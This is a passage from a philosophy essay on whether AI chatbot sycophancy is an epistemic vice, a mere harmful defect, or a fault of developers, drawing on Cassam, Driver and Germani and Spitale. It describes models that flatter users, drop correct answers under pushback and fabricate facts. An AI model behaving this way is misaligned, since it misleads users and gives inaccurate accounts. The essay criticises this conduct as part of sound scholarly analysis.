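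This broader reading covers too much on its own. A priest who keeps confessions secret and a doctor who never discusses her patients both systematically stop other people from knowing things, but neither has an epistemic vice. Presumably this is because outsiders have no claim to the knowledge, so the priest and the doctor deserve no criticism for withholding it. A tenant who asks about her own deposit, however, does have a claim to an honest answer. The broader reading is therefore plausible as long as Cassam keeps his further requirement that a vice merit blame or criticism.

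Someone who holds that an epistemic vice must harm its owner's own knowledge could still argue that some sycophantic models have one. If models can know things at all, a model that abandons a right answer because the user objects has failed to keep its own knowledge. This wouldn't apply to a model that still represents the right answer internally while telling the user what she wants to hear. But it would be strange if only the first model had an epistemic vice, since the user ends up with the same wrong answer either way.

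### Blame and criticism

Cassam holds that attitudes and ways of thinking can be vices, so a model could have a vice without having a character. This point has limited force, because anyone who doubts that models have characters is likely to doubt that they think. But a narrow tendency to treat a user's opinion as evidence is easier to attribute to a model than a whole personality.

The requirement of blame is harder to meet, because Cassam ties blame to what someone could change through her own mental efforts, and the models people ordinarily use can't retrain themselves. A user can often make a model more critical by telling it to be, but that change comes from outside, as when pills treat insomnia. The developers do have control, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its flattering update within days. If anyone is to blame for a sycophantic model, it is most likely its developers.

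Whether the model can be criticized for sycophancy depends on whether the habit reflects badly on it as a thinker. Like dogmatism and unlike blindness, sycophancy is a way of treating evidence and other people's opinions, which is some reason to think it does. But a single instruction can make the same model more or less deferential, which suggests that the habit is not very deep. This isn't decisive, since many people also become more agreeable around their boss.

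Dolin mentions that Plakias (2020) regards underconfidence as an intellectual vice open to criticism, but directs the criticism at people's environments rather than at the people. A model's sycophancy might likewise meet the condition for being a vice because its training deserves criticism. But a factory that gives a whole town lead poisoning also deserves criticism, and the damage to people's thinking is still an injury, not a vice.

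On Cassam's account, there is a good case that a sycophantic model obstructs knowledge and a poor case that it is blameworthy, while whether it is open to criticism remains unresolved. On Kotsonis's broader account, a vice may consist in causing epistemic harm to other people. That would remove the doubt about whose knowledge has to be obstructed, but it wouldn't show that the model is a thinker anyone can criticise.

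### Bad trait, vice and vicious model

People who argue about whether a model has a vice may be disagreeing about three different claims: that the model's sycophancy is bad, that it is a vice, and that the model is vicious.

Calling a model's sycophancy bad, like calling a leaking roof bad, is a claim about its effects. Every account in this tradition allows this verdict, and experiments can support it directly. Cheng and colleagues claim only this when they conclude that sycophancy is "widespread and harmful".

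A trait must do more than slight net harm to count as a vice. Hartman and Bronson object that Driver treats every good trait as a virtue, although virtues are supposed to be excellences and not merely traits that do a little good. They compare this to ignoring the difference between being bad and being blameworthy. The same objection applies to vices. An adviser's humming may annoy her clients slightly more than it amuses them, but it would be silly to call it a vice. Siding with users in quarrels seems serious enough to count as one, while telling a user that he has asked a great question may not be.

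"Vice" can also mean a type of trait that belongs on the general list of vices. Cassam puts dogmatism on the list partly because people can overcome it, even if the young Taliban recruit can't. Sycophancy belongs there too, since people can learn to give bad news. One could then say that a model has a vice, meaning only that its trait is a vice in people. This may be what Eisikovits and Turner mean by an algorithmic vice. But a parrot that repeats insults also does something that would be a vice in a person, and few of us would say that the parrot has a vice.

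Calling a model vicious is a judgment of the model as a whole, which a single vice doesn't usually justify, even in people. Someone who is kind, honest and very vain has a vice but isn't a vicious person. Similarly, a model that flatters people about their poetry might be careful to give them accurate information about their medicines. Fileva would also object to judging whoever has a disposition by its effects, which we use to decide whether to discourage it.

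It is also hard to say whether a judgment about a model's character applies to ChatGPT as a whole or to a particular version. If it applies to ChatGPT as a whole, then ChatGPT became more vicious over the weekend of OpenAI's flattering update and later improved. It seems more natural to say that one version had a bad trait that the previous version lacked or had to a lesser degree. This description leaves open whether either version was vicious.

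### Whether "vice" says more than "harmful defect"

If effects are all that matter, a vice is just a disposition that does harm, and replacing the word "vice" with "harmful defect" loses nothing. The word can add something only on theories with further conditions, such as Driver's and Cassam's.

"Defect" may differ from "vice" in suggesting a malfunction. The hospital thermometer fails to do what its makers intended, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. DeVilling says of confident fabrication that it "is not a bug". Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, add that disagreement can put users off, so an agreeable model may make economic sense for the company that sells it. "Vice" doesn't imply a malfunction, but neither does "design defect", which lawyers use for products that are dangerous even when built as planned.

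The Aristotelian idea of vice includes a useful warning that someone can miss the mean in either direction. The opposite of the obsequious person is the quarrelsome one, who objects to everything. A developer who thinks only of removing a defect might overcorrect and produce a quarrelsome model. Still, an engineer could give the same warning by asking for a model that responds to evidence rather than mere opinion.

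"Vice" also suggests a general trait that shows itself in many situations. We expect a man who is sycophantic about his boss's business plans to be sycophantic about his boss's golf too. The results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that this expectation may be misleading for models, because a developer who fixes factual deference may not have fixed excessive praise. An advantage of the term "harmful defect" here is that it doesn't imply a general trait.

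The word "vice" most clearly adds that it makes sense to reproach whoever has the trait. People do reproach chatbots, and often get an apology. But we would expect a sycophantic model to apologise even if the complaint were unfounded. The model that invented a time in Tokyo apologised when the user was right to object, but other models have dropped correct answers because users objected. The kind adviser would probably also accept the criticism that she is too agreeable, but she might then practise giving bad news, whereas a model's apology doesn't by itself change how it answers the next user.

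Germani and Spitale think calling a model "sycophantic" is harmful because it encourages people to blame the model and overlook the rewards that shaped it. They recommend calling a model "complacent" if it tends not to question what users tell it, and reserving "sycophantic" for people, including developers and executives. Well-meaning developers can produce a complacent model by accident, though developers who want to please users can also exploit its complacency deliberately. Complacency can also be measured, for example by how often a model accepts a false premise or corrects a mistake without being asked.

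The proposal makes responsibility clearer, but it still uses the language of vice. Patients who call a surgeon complacent are criticising the surgeon, and Germani and Spitale say that the word came to mean "epistemic or moral laxity". Because complacency requires no scheme for winning favour, it is a better example than flattery of a vice that requires no bad motive. On a consequence-based account, renaming the trait makes no difference, since the tenants would be just as overconfident after talking to a complacent model.

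Calling sycophancy a vice also needn't distract anyone from the developers' responsibility for it. Eisikovits and Turner call it a vice and still propose that companies publish audits of their models' sycophancy and that courts consider holding the companies responsible for the harm it causes.

The strictest theories of vice may not clearly separate vices from defects, even in people. Klijnman describes one response to Battaly's responsibility problem that counts some cognitive defects as vices. Someone who accepts this response has less reason to exclude a model's sycophancy just because the model can't control it. But the response widens the meaning of "vice" until it is close to "harmful defect", and the disagreement about models is then mostly about which word to use.

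The word "vice" may be more useful for describing people and companies than models. In *The dark side of technomoral life*, Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) argue that AI ethics relies on a few concepts, such as autonomy, justice and fairness, and favours positive ones, such as virtue and flourishing. They propose working towards a framework of vices for AI. Such a framework could apply to people and companies even if it remains unsettled whether models have characters. Suppose a company's own tests show that a model misleads its users, and the company releases it anyway because users like it. The managers could have done otherwise, and they may be greedy or negligent in the ordinary sense. Calling the model defective would leave out this criticism of the managers, and calling the model vicious might direct the criticism at the wrong target.
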